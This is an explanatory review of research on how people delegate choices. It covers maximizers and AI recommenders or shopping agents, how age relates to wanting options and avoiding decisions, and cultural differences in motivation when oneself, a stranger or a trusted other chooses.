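Cheek and Schwartz's definition of a maximizer explicitly excludes someone who wants the best but simply buys the top-rated product in *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests products. By the same reasoning, a traveller who asks an AI agent for the best hotel and takes its answer is not a maximizer. Whether maximizers delegate therefore depends partly on the definition. It is more useful to ask whether people who want the best delegate more, and whether people who like to compare options delegate less.

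### Why maximizers might welcome a recommender, or distrust it

A recommender is a system that suggests products, usually based on what it knows about the customer. It can make searching easier by filtering and summarizing the options. If it reduces the penalty for studying each hotel from 2 points to 0.5, the best threshold rises from 80 to 90. The traveller then looks at ten hotels on average instead of five, and her expected result improves from 80 points to 90. Someone who insists on studying 30 hotels benefits much more, improving from about 37 points to about 82. AI agents might reduce the penalty further, since, as *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) points out, they can scan more products than a person can. By this reasoning, maximizers should be especially keen on recommenders.

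The opposite prediction is that maximizers will be less willing than satisficers to accept a recommendation, because it is harder for them to check. A satisficer only has to see whether the recommended hotel is good enough, but a maximizer wants to know whether it is the best and so has to look at the others, which is the work the system was supposed to save. A maximizer who is prone to regret may also keep wondering about the hotels the system left out. Kim (2023), in *Maximizers’ Reactance to Algorithm-Recommended Options*, adds that maximizers see their choices as expressions of who they are and so may resent a machine's involvement.

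Checking how well a system knows her tastes matters less to a traveller who treats its recommendation as advice than to one who lets it choose. Suppose the system studies 30 hotels and recommends one. If it knows her tastes perfectly, the hotel is worth about 97 points to her on average. If it knows nothing about them, the hotel is worth 50, the same as a random one. Studying the recommended hotel takes 2 points off her total, and she can return to her own search if the hotel is worth less than 80. She then gets about 95 points on average with the good system and 80 with the useless one, the same as she would get without a system. If she lets the system book a hotel she hasn't studied, she gets about 97 with the good system and 50 with the useless one. That is better than searching for herself only if she is at least 64% sure that the system is the good one.

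### Experiments with recommendations as advice

In *Investigating the Decision-Making Behavior of Maximizers and Satisficers*, Jugovac, Nunes and Jannach (2018) asked people, mostly from Brazil and Germany, to choose hotels in three cities for fictitious travellers. A recommender system presented ten ranked hotels for each city, and participants could ask for up to 40. Of the 109 people who finished, Jugovac and colleagues excluded 19 who had been implausibly quick or slow, then divided the rest at the median score on the 2002 scale.

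Maximizers did not search more than satisficers. They took an average of 4.9 minutes per choice, compared with 5.6, and both groups picked a hotel around sixth on the list. Maximizers opened explanations of the recommendations slightly more often (10.5 times against 8.6), as they might if they wanted to check the system's work, but this and all the other differences were small enough to be due to chance.

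Jugovac and colleagues suggest that recommendations may reduce or remove the difference between maximizers and satisficers. That is possible, but everyone in the experiment had recommendations, so we can't tell whether the same people would have differed without them. They also weren't choosing a holiday they would take. In another experiment that Jugovac and colleagues cite, giving people a shortlist made more of them behave like maximizers. This is consistent with the hotel arithmetic, because making comparison easier raises the best threshold and makes it worth looking at more options.

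Kim's second experiment fits the idea that maximizers resent recommendations, but only when they are looking for something they like. Kim asked 100 people to imagine browsing a cheese website that offered AI recommendations. Some were told to find a cheese they really liked, and the others to learn about cheese. Kim then measured reactance, the irritation people feel when something seems to restrict their freedom. Among people looking for a cheese they liked, those who scored higher on maximizing found the recommendations more disturbing and intrusive (a correlation of .36). Among those who were only learning, the correlation was −.10. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant.

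Yet the maximizers were no less willing to use the recommendations. The correlation between maximizing and intending to use them was .09 in one group and .04 in the other. Kim used the seven-item scale, which measures wanting the best but not the habit of comparing, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who compare options a lot would have reacted differently.

For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Comparing User Behavior in Information Retrieval Using Traditional Search Engines and LLMs*, Khodakov gave 28 people, mostly students, two research tasks, including identifying what was wrong with apples in photographs. Half used the search engine DuckDuckGo and half used a chatbot running the AI model Grok 4.3. The chatbot users visited far fewer websites and were more satisfied, giving average ratings of 4.3 and 5.1 out of 7 for the two tasks, compared with 3.4 and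 3.3 among the search engine users.

Wanting the best option made no reliable difference to how much people preferred the chatbot, but their habit of searching did. The chatbot's advantage in satisfaction was largest among people who usually search little, and it disappeared among those who search a lot. One possible explanation is that people who like to compare options dislike a system that does the comparing out of sight. But each group had only 14 people, which is very few for a result of this kind. Participants also rated their satisfaction without knowing whether their answers were right, and nearly all the answers were wrong with either tool.

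*Consumer reactions to recommendation agents* (2023) suggests the opposite. In two experiments, satisficers felt more uncertain about decisions that involved a recommendation agent. Risk aversion also affected the results, so decision style may not fully explain them.

### Letting the system choose

Kim's first study came closer to measuring delegation. It asked 151 people whether they would rather have a choice "made entirely by the AI algorithm" (1) or entirely by themselves (7). The average was 5.3, so on average people leaned toward deciding for themselves. People who scored higher on maximizing tended to feel more restricted by recommendations (a correlation of .26), and people who felt more restricted tended to prefer choosing for themselves. Kim concludes that maximizing indirectly makes people keep their choices.

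The correlation between maximizing and wanting to choose, however, was −.01. In Kim's analysis, each additional point of maximizing raises the preference for choosing oneself by 0.13 points through resentment and lowers it by 0.14 points through everything else. The second figure isn't statistically reliable, but it would make sense if maximizers also expected the algorithm to find something better. Both predictions could then be right, with the two effects canceling out. In any case, a company couldn't have used a customer's maximizing score to predict whether that customer wanted to let the AI choose.

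How a company describes a recommender may matter more. Syracuse University's *Sense of Autonomy Enhances Consumer Decision Making with AI* (2025) describes a study in a fashion shop where an AI mirror scanned customers and recommended clothes. Customers bought more and were more satisfied when the shop's messages emphasized that the AI was only helping, not taking over. Because the mirror only made recommendations, customers always had the right to decide, and the messages changed how they felt about that right.

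A system can also leave more of the choice to the user by recommending several products. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) models a shopping assistant that has incomplete information about what its user likes. The user can make the effort to explain more, or the assistant can offer more products for the user to look through. Combining the two generally works best. A traveller who enjoys comparing hotels might prefer a longer list, while one who hates it might prefer to answer more questions.

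When an agent completes the purchase itself, the user gets no list of options to look through. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* examines how agents making such purchases respond to a product's position on the page, promotions and sponsorship, as well as to its price and ratings. This matters to a maximizer because an agent that favours whatever is at the top of the page has not really searched for the best option.

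Maximizers might be happier to let an AI agent decide for them if they can undo its choice, for example by cancelling a hotel room it booked. Cheek and Schwartz cite research in which maximizers were less satisfied than satisficers after decisions they could not reverse, but more satisfied after decisions they could, at least in the short term. The people in that research made the decisions themselves, so the result may not hold when an AI decides.

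## Age and the wish to be involved

Older Americans want fewer options than younger ones, and in several studies they were more likely to avoid choosing at all. But the evidence on whether they want others to decide for them is mixed, and a survey of American adults found that older people were less keen on making decisions with others. A retired man might want only three hotels to choose from and put off the choice for a month, yet ask nobody's advice and refuse to let his son book. Nearly all of this research is about human advisers and delegates.

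### How many options people want

In *Older Adults Prefer Less Choice Than Young Adults*, Reed, Mikels and Simon (2008) asked 99 Cornell undergraduates (average age 20) and 102 people from two senior centres in New York City (average age 78) how many options they would like in six kinds of decision. Participants also chose from seven numbers between 2 and 26 the number of options that would satisfy them most. The researchers averaged the two answers.

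| Decision | Students | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription drug plans | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| Physicians | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| Hospitals | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Cars | 19.5 | 6.0 |
| Apartments | 9.5 | 5.7 |
| Jams | 8.6 | 5.3 |

Overall, the students wanted an average of 9.8 options and the older adults 4.8. Some students asked for very many cars, which raised their average, but without cars the figures would still be about 7.9 and 4.7. Reed and colleagues used logarithms to stop very large answers from dominating their analysis. On that scale the age gap works out at about 1.2 standard deviations, which is large. Among the older adults, too, older people tended to want fewer options (r = −.45).

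The question didn't specify whether extra options would be better or cheaper. Reed and colleagues point out that students may have assumed more options would increase competition and lower prices, while older adults may not have. In a later experiment, Mikels, Reed and Simon asked 53 older and 53 younger adults how much they would pay for a wider choice of drug coverage (*Older Adults Place Lower Value on Choice Relative to Young Adults*, 2009). The older adults valued it less.

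Both experiments used drug plans because of a change in Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. From 2006, people on Medicare could get prescription drug coverage by choosing a plan from a private insurer. They had an average of 42 plans to choose from in 2006 and 55 in 2007, more than ten times as many as the older adults in the 2008 experiment wanted. About 4.4 million of the 43 million people who could enrol didn't choose a plan and remained without drug coverage.

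These figures don't show that older people are especially prone to give up, because younger people do it too. In *Aging and choice*, Tanius, Wood and colleagues (2009) cite a study of almost 800,000 employees in which the number who joined a retirement plan was 1.5 to 2 percent lower for every ten additional plans offered. In their own experiment, 96 adults under 65 and 96 older ones chose from either 6 or 24 invented drug plans, one of which was clearly the best. People with 24 plans were less likely to find it. Older adults did not choose worse than younger ones after Tanius and colleagues adjusted for skill with numbers and mental speed, both of which affected people's choices. Because older people tend to be slower, the adjusted result may understate how hard the task was for them.

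People who want fewer options may still want to choose for themselves. A woman who would like four drug plans instead of 55 still means to choose one, and with only four she may be better able to choose without help. But whoever cuts the 55 plans to four makes much of the decision. Tanius and colleagues cite research in which most older adults said they would rather have a single plan offered by the government, which would leave them almost nothing to decide. That may be because choosing a drug plan is difficult and dull, and they might feel differently about choosing an apartment.

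Older people don't always want fewer options. *Age differences in option choice* reports that older adults picked more optional extras for a medical examination than younger adults did, though not for a travel package. Unlike rival drug plans, extras can be combined, so people don't need to work out which one is best.

### Avoiding a decision

Chen, Ma and Pethtel (2011) compared 92 younger and 92 older adults in an experiment and found that the older group was more inclined to defer choices that involved a trade-off. Nolte and Löckenhoff (2025), in *What Factors are Associated with Age Differences In Intentional Decision Avoidance?*, found the same tendency across adult life in two US studies, with 164 and 485 adults. Older people avoided more choices, and avoiding them improved their mood more than it did for younger people.

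Nolte and Löckenhoff also examined cognitive load, or how mentally demanding people found the decisions. People who reported a higher load avoided more choices, but this did not explain why older people avoided more than younger ones. In the larger study, half the participants did a writing exercise meant to reduce avoidance. It made the decisions feel less demanding and improved people's feelings about them, but it did not reduce avoidance.

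People who avoid making a choice may still have judged the options. In *Age Differences in Open-Ended Decision Evaluations and Their Implications for Decision Avoidance* (2024), Nolte and Löckenhoff had 227 adults write down what they liked and disliked about the options in four health and consumer decisions. Older people focused more on what they disliked. Among middle-aged and older adults, but not younger ones, people who focused more on dislikes were also more likely to avoid choosing. Nolte and Löckenhoff suggest that older people may have stricter standards or be less willing to accept a drawback in exchange for an advantage. A traveller who rejects all four hotels she looks at has avoided booking, but she has not shown that she wants someone else to book for her.

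Questionnaires give the opposite result from these studies. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the association between age and degrees*, Leon, Weidemann and Bailey (2025) combined 19 studies with 7,969 participants. People rated statements such as "I postpone decision-making whenever possible" and "I do not like to take responsibility for making decisions." Older people described themselves as slightly less avoidant, with an average correlation of −.09 between age and avoidance. The correlation was −.12 for statements about putting decisions off or passing them on to others, and −.06, which is not reliably different from zero, for statements about depending on other people's advice and support.

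Leon and colleagues' figures imply that the underlying correlation varies widely between studies, with a standard deviation of about .18, twice the size of the average correlation. So in some groups, older people may well describe themselves as more avoidant than younger people do.

The two kinds of evidence might conflict because they concern different decisions. *Age, Anger, and Gratitude* also found older people less avoidant on a questionnaire about everyday decisions, and it raises the possibility that they avoid decisions mainly when those are stressful. Much of the research that found more avoidance was about health and money. People may also forget the decisions they avoided, or prefer not to admit to them. And a 75-year-old who already has a doctor and an insurance plan may have less reason than a 25-year-old to pick new ones when a researcher offers them.

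### Deciding with other people

In *Age Differences in Social Decision-Making Preferences and Perceived Ability*, Smith, Strough and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,075 American adults aged 18 to 93. Older people were less likely to prefer making decisions with others. The preference weakened with age until about 50, strengthened slightly until about 60 and then weakened again.

A lack of confidence doesn't seem to explain why older people were less keen to decide with others. People who thought they were worse at making decisions than others their age were keener to decide with others. *Individual Differences in Social Decision-Making Preferences* (Smith, 2020), a thesis that uses the same national panel, found that older people tended to rate themselves lower in this comparison. That should have made them keener too, so some other influence must have outweighed it.

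*Variations in Decision-Making Profiles by Age and Gender* (Delaney, Strough and colleagues, 2015) is an earlier analysis of the 1,075 panel members. It grouped people who gave similar answers to a questionnaire about how they make important decisions. Each additional year of age raised the odds of belonging to an independent, self-controlled group by about 1%, or about 50% over 40 years. Age wasn't reliably linked to being in the group that relied on other people. Delaney and colleagues caution that the questionnaire can't distinguish someone who consults experts to get the best result from someone who leaves the decision to others. These analyses draw on the same panel, so they provide less evidence than separate surveys would.

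One other sample gives some independent support. Wild and Löckenhoff (2023), in *Age Differences in Social Network Preferences*, asked 432 adults how they would choose an apartment, a car, a physician and an insurance plan. Older people said they would consult fewer people, less often, and would be less likely to turn to professionals or distant acquaintances. They did not regard other people's involvement as less helpful.

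These seem to be the same 432 people whose avoidance of decisions Nolte and Löckenhoff (2023) studied in *To Choose or Not to Choose*, since the sample size, average age and spread of ages all match. If so, the older people in the sample were both more likely to avoid decisions and less inclined to consult anyone about them, so avoiding a decision isn't the same as wanting help with it.

### Letting someone else decide

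Research on delegation is less consistent. Delaney and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Finucane and others in which adults aged 65 to 94 were more likely than younger adults to say they delegated decisions. They also cite interviews with people aged 53 to 84, some of whom wanted relatives to choose their financial and health plans, while others did not want to burden their families. People in the second group might be glad to delegate if it didn't create work for anyone they knew.

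When money is at stake, younger people sometimes delegate more than older people. In *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*, Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025) gave 674 American online workers a series of investment problems. For each problem, participants could pay 25 cents to have their own choice count or let "Pat" decide. Pat was a person who had made the choices most common among earlier participants, but they didn't know what Pat had chosen. According to the *Online Appendix for When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control* (2025), people under 33 let Pat decide more often than older people did, by 4 percentage points when keeping the decision meant reusing an earlier choice and by 10 points when it meant making a new one. But Dykstra and colleagues split the sample only at age 33, so the result may not apply to people in their seventies.

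In medicine, researchers often measure how far patients want to be involved with the Control Preferences Scale, which Degner and colleagues developed. In the original version, patients compare five cards, each with a cartoon and a statement, two at a time until all five are in order of preference. *Predicting the preferences for involvement in medical decision making among patients* describes a German version with these roles:

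1. The patient decides alone.
2. The patient decides after considering the doctor's opinion.
3. The patient and the doctor decide together.
4. The doctor decides after seriously considering the patient's opinion.
5. The doctor decides alone.

The scale distinguishes wanting to make the decision from wanting to be involved in it. Patients who pick the fourth card want the doctor to listen carefully but make the decision, while those who pick the second want the doctor's advice but intend to decide themselves.

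Researchers usually combine the roles into broader groups, and their choice of groups affects the results. *Configural frequency analysis as a method of determining patients' preferred decision-making roles*, which concerns dialysis patients, counts the first two roles as active, the third as collaborative and the last two as passive. *Shared Decision-Making and Role Preference Among Patients With Schizophrenia in Malaysia* counts the first three as autonomous. A patient who wants to share the decision would be "collaborative" in the dialysis study and "autonomous" in the Malaysian one. Anyone comparing age differences between countries would first have to go back to the five original answer options.

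Preferences also vary with the patients' situation. *Translation and cultural adaption of the control preference scale* tested the scale on 152 patients and parents in a Danish hospital. Most preferred to share decisions, and more of the rest wanted a passive role than an active one. But in *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, 48% of 71 kidney transplant patients wanted an active role, 44% a collaborative one and 8% a passive one. People who have lived with a transplant may know more about their treatment than people waiting in an emergency department. If older patients are more common in one setting than the other, a comparison by age could easily reflect the difference between settings instead.

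### Why older people might choose less

One possible explanation is that thinking through a decision takes more effort with age. The experiment with Pat shows that such effort can lead people to delegate. Participants let Pat decide 31% of the time when they could reuse an earlier choice, and 55% of the time when they had to consider the options for the first time. Older people also have more trouble with some kinds of information. In a study that Tanius and colleagues cite, they made mistakes on 25% of questions about health plans, compared with 9% for younger people.

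However, mental effort explains the age differences less well than it explains delegation in general. In the 2023 study of 432 adults, people who found decisions harder avoided more of them, but older people did not find them harder, and their scores on tests of cognitive ability didn't explain their avoidance either. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* cites research in which older people had less difficulty choosing from many options than younger adults and adolescents, and were less dissatisfied afterwards. They might have less difficulty because they don't try to compare every option, which would spare them much of the effort.

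Another explanation is that older people care more about how a decision makes them feel. According to socioemotional selectivity theory, which Reed and colleagues discuss, younger adults tend to seek knowledge, while older adults prioritize emotionally meaningful goals and managing their feelings. Avoiding an unpleasant choice would then make sense, and older people did feel better after avoiding one in the 2025 studies. Yet in the 2023 study, age was unrelated to how people felt while deciding, and feelings did not consistently predict avoidance. Older people's tendency to dwell on what they disliked is also hard to reconcile with the idea that they are trying to feel good.

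Experience could help explain why older people want fewer options without wanting others to decide. Someone who has bought eight cars may know which three models are worth a look. Leon and colleagues suggest that experience makes older people more decisive, but they did not test this. In the experiment with Pat, participants who had already considered the problems once, but still had to choose again, let Pat decide 46% of the time instead of 55%. This is limited evidence, because spending a few minutes on investment problems is very different from buying cars over decades.

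Poor health might make people more willing to leave decisions, especially medical ones, to others. Nolte and Löckenhoff accounted for health, among other factors, in their 2023 study, and it did not explain avoidance. Studies with the Control Preferences Scale mostly use patients, so they can't easily show what healthy people of the same age would want.

### Age or year of birth

The older adults in these studies differ from the younger ones in birth cohort (when they were born) as well as in age. People born in the 1930s grew up with fewer products in the shops, and many were used to doctors who made decisions without asking, so they may have wanted fewer options all their lives.

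A cross-sectional study surveys people of different ages at one time, and it can't separate the two explanations. Suppose that the number of options someone wants changes by *a* for each year they age, by *b* for each year later they were born, and by *p* for each calendar year that passes, because of changes that affect everyone. Three comparisons are possible:

- In a single survey, a person who is one year older was also born one year earlier. The difference between them is *a* − *b*.
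- When researchers survey the same people again a year later, the people are a year older and the calendar has moved on by a year. The change is *a* + *p*.
- When researchers compare this year's 70-year-olds with next year's, the later group was born a year later and answers a year later. The difference is *b* + *p*.

The third result is the second minus the first, so the three comparisons provide only two separate facts about three unknowns. Even following people for decades does not determine the three unknowns without a further assumption, such as that *p* is zero.

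In the experiment with students and older adults, the students wanted about 10 options and people 58 years older wanted about 5, a difference of 0.086 options a year. Either ageing alone (*a* = −0.086, *b* = 0) or differences between cohorts alone (*a* = 0, *b* = 0.086) could produce this gap. If ageing explains it, the students should want about 5 options when they reach 78, in the 2060s, but if cohort differences do, they will still want about 10.

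Reed and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that the correlation of −.45 among the older adults is evidence against a cohort effect. It is weak evidence, because these adults were aged 60 to 94, a range wide enough to include cohort differences. Their results also held when they left out older adults with less than 12 years of education. That makes schooling a less likely explanation, but cohorts differ in many other ways.

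Leon and colleagues found that the link between age and avoidance did not depend on when a study came out, and suggest that it might therefore be due to ageing. But a steady cohort effect would produce the same result. If each cohort differs from the one before by the same amount, every survey will show the same gap between older and younger people, whatever the year.

Some evidence suggests that preferences have changed over time. *Representativeness of personality and involvement preferences in a web-based survey* compares its results on the Control Preferences Scale with data Degner and Sloan published 27 years earlier, and notes a general shift toward collaborative and active roles. The samples differed, so the comparison is rough. If the shift is real, people who are 75 now may want more say in their treatment than people who were 75 a generation ago.

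### Older people and AI delegates

The kidney transplant trial tested an AI system that predicts risks, but the Control Preferences Scale measures how much patients want their doctor to decide, which doesn't show whether they would agree to let software decide.

An older woman who refuses to let an AI agent book her trip might want to decide for herself, or she might not know how such agents work. Researchers could find out which by offering her a human delegate and an AI that perform equally well. If she refuses both, she probably wants to decide for herself. If she accepts only the human, she objects to something about the AI, and several weeks of practice with it would show whether unfamiliarity was the obstacle. Practice might also make her less willing to use the agent, if she learns that it makes mistakes.

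The difference between the effects of ageing and of birth cohort matters especially for AI. People now aged 75 first encountered AI agents late in life, while those now aged 20 will have used them for over 50 years by the time they reach 75. Even if a survey today showed that older people were much less willing to let AI decide, a company could not assume that its younger customers would become less willing with age.

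## Personal choice and choices made by trusted others

People who leave a decision to someone else may care a great deal about who makes it. The best-known evidence comes from *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (Iyengar and Lepper, 1999), which found that Anglo American children were most motivated by tasks they had chosen themselves, while Asian American children were most motivated by tasks that people they trusted had chosen for them.

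These experiments measured intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. That differs from the intrinsic value of a decision right, since a child might enjoy a game more after choosing it but still be unwilling to give up anything for the right to choose. The children also didn't delegate their choices, because the experimenters decided which children could choose.

### Anagrams and a maths game

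The first study took place in Japantown, San Francisco, with children aged seven to nine. In the TED talk *The art of choosing*, Iyengar describes how an adult called Miss Smith showed some of the children six piles of anagram puzzles and let each child pick a pile and a marker to write with. Miss Smith told a second group which pile and marker to use, and falsely told a third group that their mothers had picked for them. Every child without a choice got puzzles that another child had chosen, so differences in the puzzles could not explain the results.

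Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008), in *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes*, report that Iyengar and Lepper's sample was 53 Anglo American and 52 Asian American children, which works out at 17 or 18 from each group in each condition. Iyengar and Lepper measured how well the children did and how long they chose to keep solving anagrams in a free period afterwards.

According to a transcript of Iyengar's talk on Digitalcast, Anglo American children solved two and a half times as many anagrams when they chose for themselves as when someone else chose for them, whether that was Miss Smith or their mothers. Some were visibly embarrassed to hear that their mothers had been consulted, and a girl named Mary said, "You asked my mother?" Asian American children did best when they believed their mothers had chosen, less well when they chose for themselves, and worst when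 Miss Smith chose.

The second study replaced mothers with classmates, who had no authority over the children. In it, 41 Anglo American and 47 Asian American fifth graders, usually aged ten or eleven, played a computer game that taught maths. Some made a few trivial choices, such as which icon to use as a game piece. For others, the experimenters assigned the icons and said that either the child's classmates or third graders at a rival school had picked them. Iyengar and Lepper then measured how much the children liked the activity, whether they wanted to do it again, how hard they tried, how much maths they learned and whether they preferred harder problems.

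Patall and colleagues converted the results of both studies into standard deviations. In the table, a plus sign means that children did better, or were keener, when they chose for themselves. In the first study, the outsider is Miss Smith and the trusted others are the children's mothers. In the second, the outsiders are the rival third graders and the trusted others are the children's classmates.

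| Measure | Anglo American, own choice against outsider's | Anglo American, own against trusted other's | Asian American, own against outsider's | Asian American, own against trusted other's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free time spent on anagrams | +2.58 | +2.74 | +1.15 | −1.06 |
| Performance on anagrams | +2.30 | +2.39 | +0.91 | −1.15 |
| Liking for the maths activity | +1.33 | +1.74 | +1.42 | −1.07 |
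| Wanting to do it again | +3.97 | +3.42 | +1.76 | −1.19 |
| Learning | +1.98 | +2.12 | +1.44 | −0.66 |
| Preferring harder problems | +1.03 | +1.67 | +0.45 | −1.72 |

Only the last column is negative. (The exception in that column is Patall and colleagues' figure for effort, +1.76, which looks like a misprint. They also report −0.07 for the Asian American children's own choices against both alternatives combined, which is impossible if the children tried much harder after choosing for themselves than in either of the other conditions.) Asian American children did much better with their own choices than with an outsider's, so they did not simply care less about choosing. A researcher who compared only those two conditions would have concluded that choice motivates both groups.

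These differences are unusually large for psychology. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 2.58 means that nearly every Anglo American child who chose the anagrams spent longer on them than the average child whose anagrams Miss Smith chose. But the groups were small, so the sizes are uncertain. With 17 children in each group, the estimate for Asian American children and their mothers is −1.06, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to −1.8, though its direction is fairly certain.

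### Why a mother's choice might motivate

Hernandez and Iyengar (2001), in *What Drives Whom?*, explain the results by who people see as the source of an action. Someone with an independent model of the self is motivated by acting on their own initiative, so having anyone else choose, whether a mother or a stranger, reduces that motivation. Someone with an interdependent model can also be motivated by acting as part of a group. A girl who thinks of herself as part of a family may treat her mother's choice of anagrams as something "we" decided, and doing them well is a way of being a good daughter. She has no such duty to third graders at a rival school and doesn't see them as part of her group, so their choice doesn't motivate her in this way.

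Asian American children might instead have been obeying their mothers in the first study, but that explanation fits the second badly, because classmates can't give orders. Or the children might have assumed that mothers and classmates know which puzzles are fun. Hernandez and Iyengar describe research in which people from interdependent cultures treat what others do as useful information. In one experiment, Polish participants deciding whether to fill out a survey gave their peers' past behavior more weight relative to their own than Americans did. But a wish for information can't easily account for the second study either, because nobody needs expert advice on which icon to use as a game piece.

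The rival third graders were younger, of lower status and from a competing school, and a child might resent their choices for any of these reasons. Miss Smith's choices are therefore a better test of how children respond to an ordinary stranger. Asian American children were still less motivated when she chose for them than when they chose for themselves, but the gap was less than half as large as among Anglo American children.

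The children's response may also depend on the situation. Hernandez and Iyengar cite an experiment with people who had experience of both Chinese and American culture. They were more inclined to attribute behaviour to the group after seeing Chinese icons, such as a dragon, and to the individual after seeing American ones, such as the flag. Asian American children also grow up with two cultures. A boy who is happy with his mother's choice at home might want to choose for himself at school. "Interdependent" would then describe how he often acts rather than a fixed trait.

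### Autonomy without independence

The results seemed to contradict the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory. According to this theory, people everywhere need autonomy, competence and relatedness (a sense of connection with others), and they lose intrinsic motivation when these needs go unmet. If choice supports autonomy, Asian American children should not have been more motivated when someone else chose for them.

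Defenders of the theory reply that this argument confuses autonomy with independence. Independence means acting without relying on other people, while autonomy means endorsing what one does, so that the action feels like one's own. For example, a woman who gladly stays at the hotel her mother picked in Lisbon, because she cares about her mother's comfort, is acting autonomously even though she relied on someone else to choose. Her brother may book his own hotel only because their father insists that he learn to manage alone. He acts independently, but he would rather have left the booking to his sister, so his action is not autonomous. On this view, the Asian American children endorsed their mothers' choices, so having someone else choose did not threaten their autonomy.

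The distinction is sensible, and evidence supports part of it. Patall and colleagues describe experiments in which Moller, Deci and Ryan gave some people a free choice and subtly pressed others toward one of the options. People who chose freely persisted longer and performed better on a later task, while those under pressure showed signs of fatigue. A person can therefore be offered a choice and still lack autonomy. The reply to Iyengar and Lepper depends on the reverse claim, that a person can have autonomy without a choice, which these experiments didn't test.

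The argument also risks being circular. If the only sign that a girl endorsed her mother's choice is that she kept solving anagrams, the theory can explain any result, because whether a child counts as autonomous depends on how motivated she turns out to be. Researchers therefore need to measure endorsement separately, for example by asking the girl before she starts whether she is doing the puzzles because she wants to or because she has to. The theory would then predict that children who feel they have to will be less motivated, whatever their culture and whoever chose.

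Hernandez and Iyengar would probably qualify that prediction. They argue that psychologists need to rethink the boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation, because people with interdependent selves may find it natural and motivating to do what others want. The two sides therefore differ most over duty. *Let Your Preference Be Your Guide?*, by Savani, Markus and Conner, cites research in which Americans felt more responsible for helping people they liked, while Indians felt obliged to help everyone, whether they liked them or not. According to self-determination theory, the Indians would be autonomous even when they helped someone they disliked, provided they had made the duty their own.

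### Closeness among Chinese children

Bao and Lam tested whether a person's relationship with whoever makes the choice matters within a single culture. Patall and colleagues describe Bao's 2005 results as only partial support for Iyengar and Lepper. Chinese students were more likely to take up a word-search task if their mothers or teachers had chosen it for them than if they had chosen it themselves. But students who were not close to their mothers or teachers said they were more motivated when they made the choice. Students who were close to their mothers did not benefit in this way from choosing for themselves.

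So Chinese children with distant mothers responded somewhat like the Anglo American children in San Francisco. Culture alone is therefore unlikely to determine whether people want a relative to choose for them, and "mother" is a poor stand-in for "someone trusted". What students did also differed from what they said. A student may start a word search because the teacher picked it and still find it dull. Self-determination theory distinguishes this kind of compliance from autonomy.

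Bao's results don't show whether closeness works the same way among Anglo Americans. In the first study by Iyengar and Lepper, Anglo American children responded about equally badly to choices made by their mothers and by Miss Smith, though presumably most of them were close to their mothers. Closeness may matter less to them, or it may matter only when children already accept that mothers make such choices. To find out, researchers would need to measure closeness in both groups. They would also need more children. With 17 in each condition, they would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, but they would need about 64 per condition to have the same chance of detecting a difference half that size.

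### How much choosing usually matters

Patall and colleagues combined 41 experiments from the United States and Canada, mainly to find out how much choice motivates people in general. In each experiment, some participants made a choice about a task and others did not. Choice raised intrinsic motivation by an average of 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.30 under a stricter assumption about how the experiments vary. At 0.36, about 64% of the people who chose would be more motivated than the average person who did not. Choice also improved effort, performance and people's sense of competence, but had no reliable effect on how much they learned afterwards.

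Even these averages may be too high. The effect was about twice as large in published experiments as in unpublished ones (0.41 against 0.20), which suggests that researchers publish disappointing results less often. When Patall and colleagues adjusted for the missing results, the average fell to between 0.21 and 0.24.

Iyengar and Lepper's results are far outside this range. Patall and colleagues treated several of them as outliers and replaced them with the next most extreme values before averaging. For example, +2.52 for the Anglo American children's free time became +1.56. A 2004 study by D'Ailly in the same collection had a more ordinary result: children's own choices raised their interest by 0.34 standard deviations compared with choices by someone significant to them, with almost no difference in effort or learning. D'Ailly's choices were more relevant to the learning task than picking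 an icon is, which might explain some of the difference. Still, repeating Iyengar and Lepper's experiments would probably produce the same pattern with much smaller effects.

Trivial choices that had nothing to do with the learning task, such as the icon in the maths game, raised motivation the most, by about 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 for a choice between activities. Patall and colleagues suggest that trivial choices take little effort, or that people use them to express who they are. But two of the eight samples behind the higher figure are Iyengar and Lepper's own, and experiments with trivial choices also differed from the others in design, so the comparison is weak evidence that people care more about trivial choices than about which activity they do.

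Patall and colleagues expected choice to matter less in some cultures, but their collection of experiments can't show whether it does. Too few experiments reported ethnicity, and the researchers left out eight samples from outside North America because so few countries were represented. *Choice doesn't always mean well-being for everyone* (2010) reports the argument of the psychologists Hazel Markus and Barry Schwartz that the American emphasis on choice is not universal, which an average from two neighbouring countries can't confirm or refute.

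### Choosing what one likes

If people choose partly with others in mind, their choices should follow their own tastes less closely. Savani and colleagues tested this in six studies with middle-class college students in Mumbai and North America. The Mumbai students were used to making choices. They had considerable spending money, and a pilot study found that they valued and practised choice in matters such as food, clothes and music about as much as the North American students did.

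Savani and colleagues ran three pairs of studies. The first pair tested whether students had definite preferences. In one of these, 90 Indian and 88 North American students saw pictures of 72 items, including shirts, cups, watches and umbrellas, and rated from 1 to 4 how much they liked each. They then rated everything again so that the researchers could check how stable the ratings were. The second pair tested how well such ratings predicted students' choices, and the third tested how students reacted when they didn't get to choose.

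Savani and colleagues expected the North Americans to form preferences faster than the Indian students, but the two groups were about equally quick. The Indian students were slower to choose, however, and less likely to choose what they had said they liked best. They were also less motivated to express their preferences through their choices. Savani and colleagues attribute these differences to a cultural model much like the interdependent one, in which choosing well may mean holding back one's own preferences.

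That explanation goes somewhat beyond the results. A student choosing a cup may be thinking of her family, or she may just think it doesn't matter much whether she gets her favourite. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Freedom and Choice, Culture and Class*, Markus describes a pen experiment that fits the second possibility. Middle-class Americans clearly preferred a pen they had chosen, whereas Indian students liked a pen equally well whether they had chosen it or an experimenter had given it to them.

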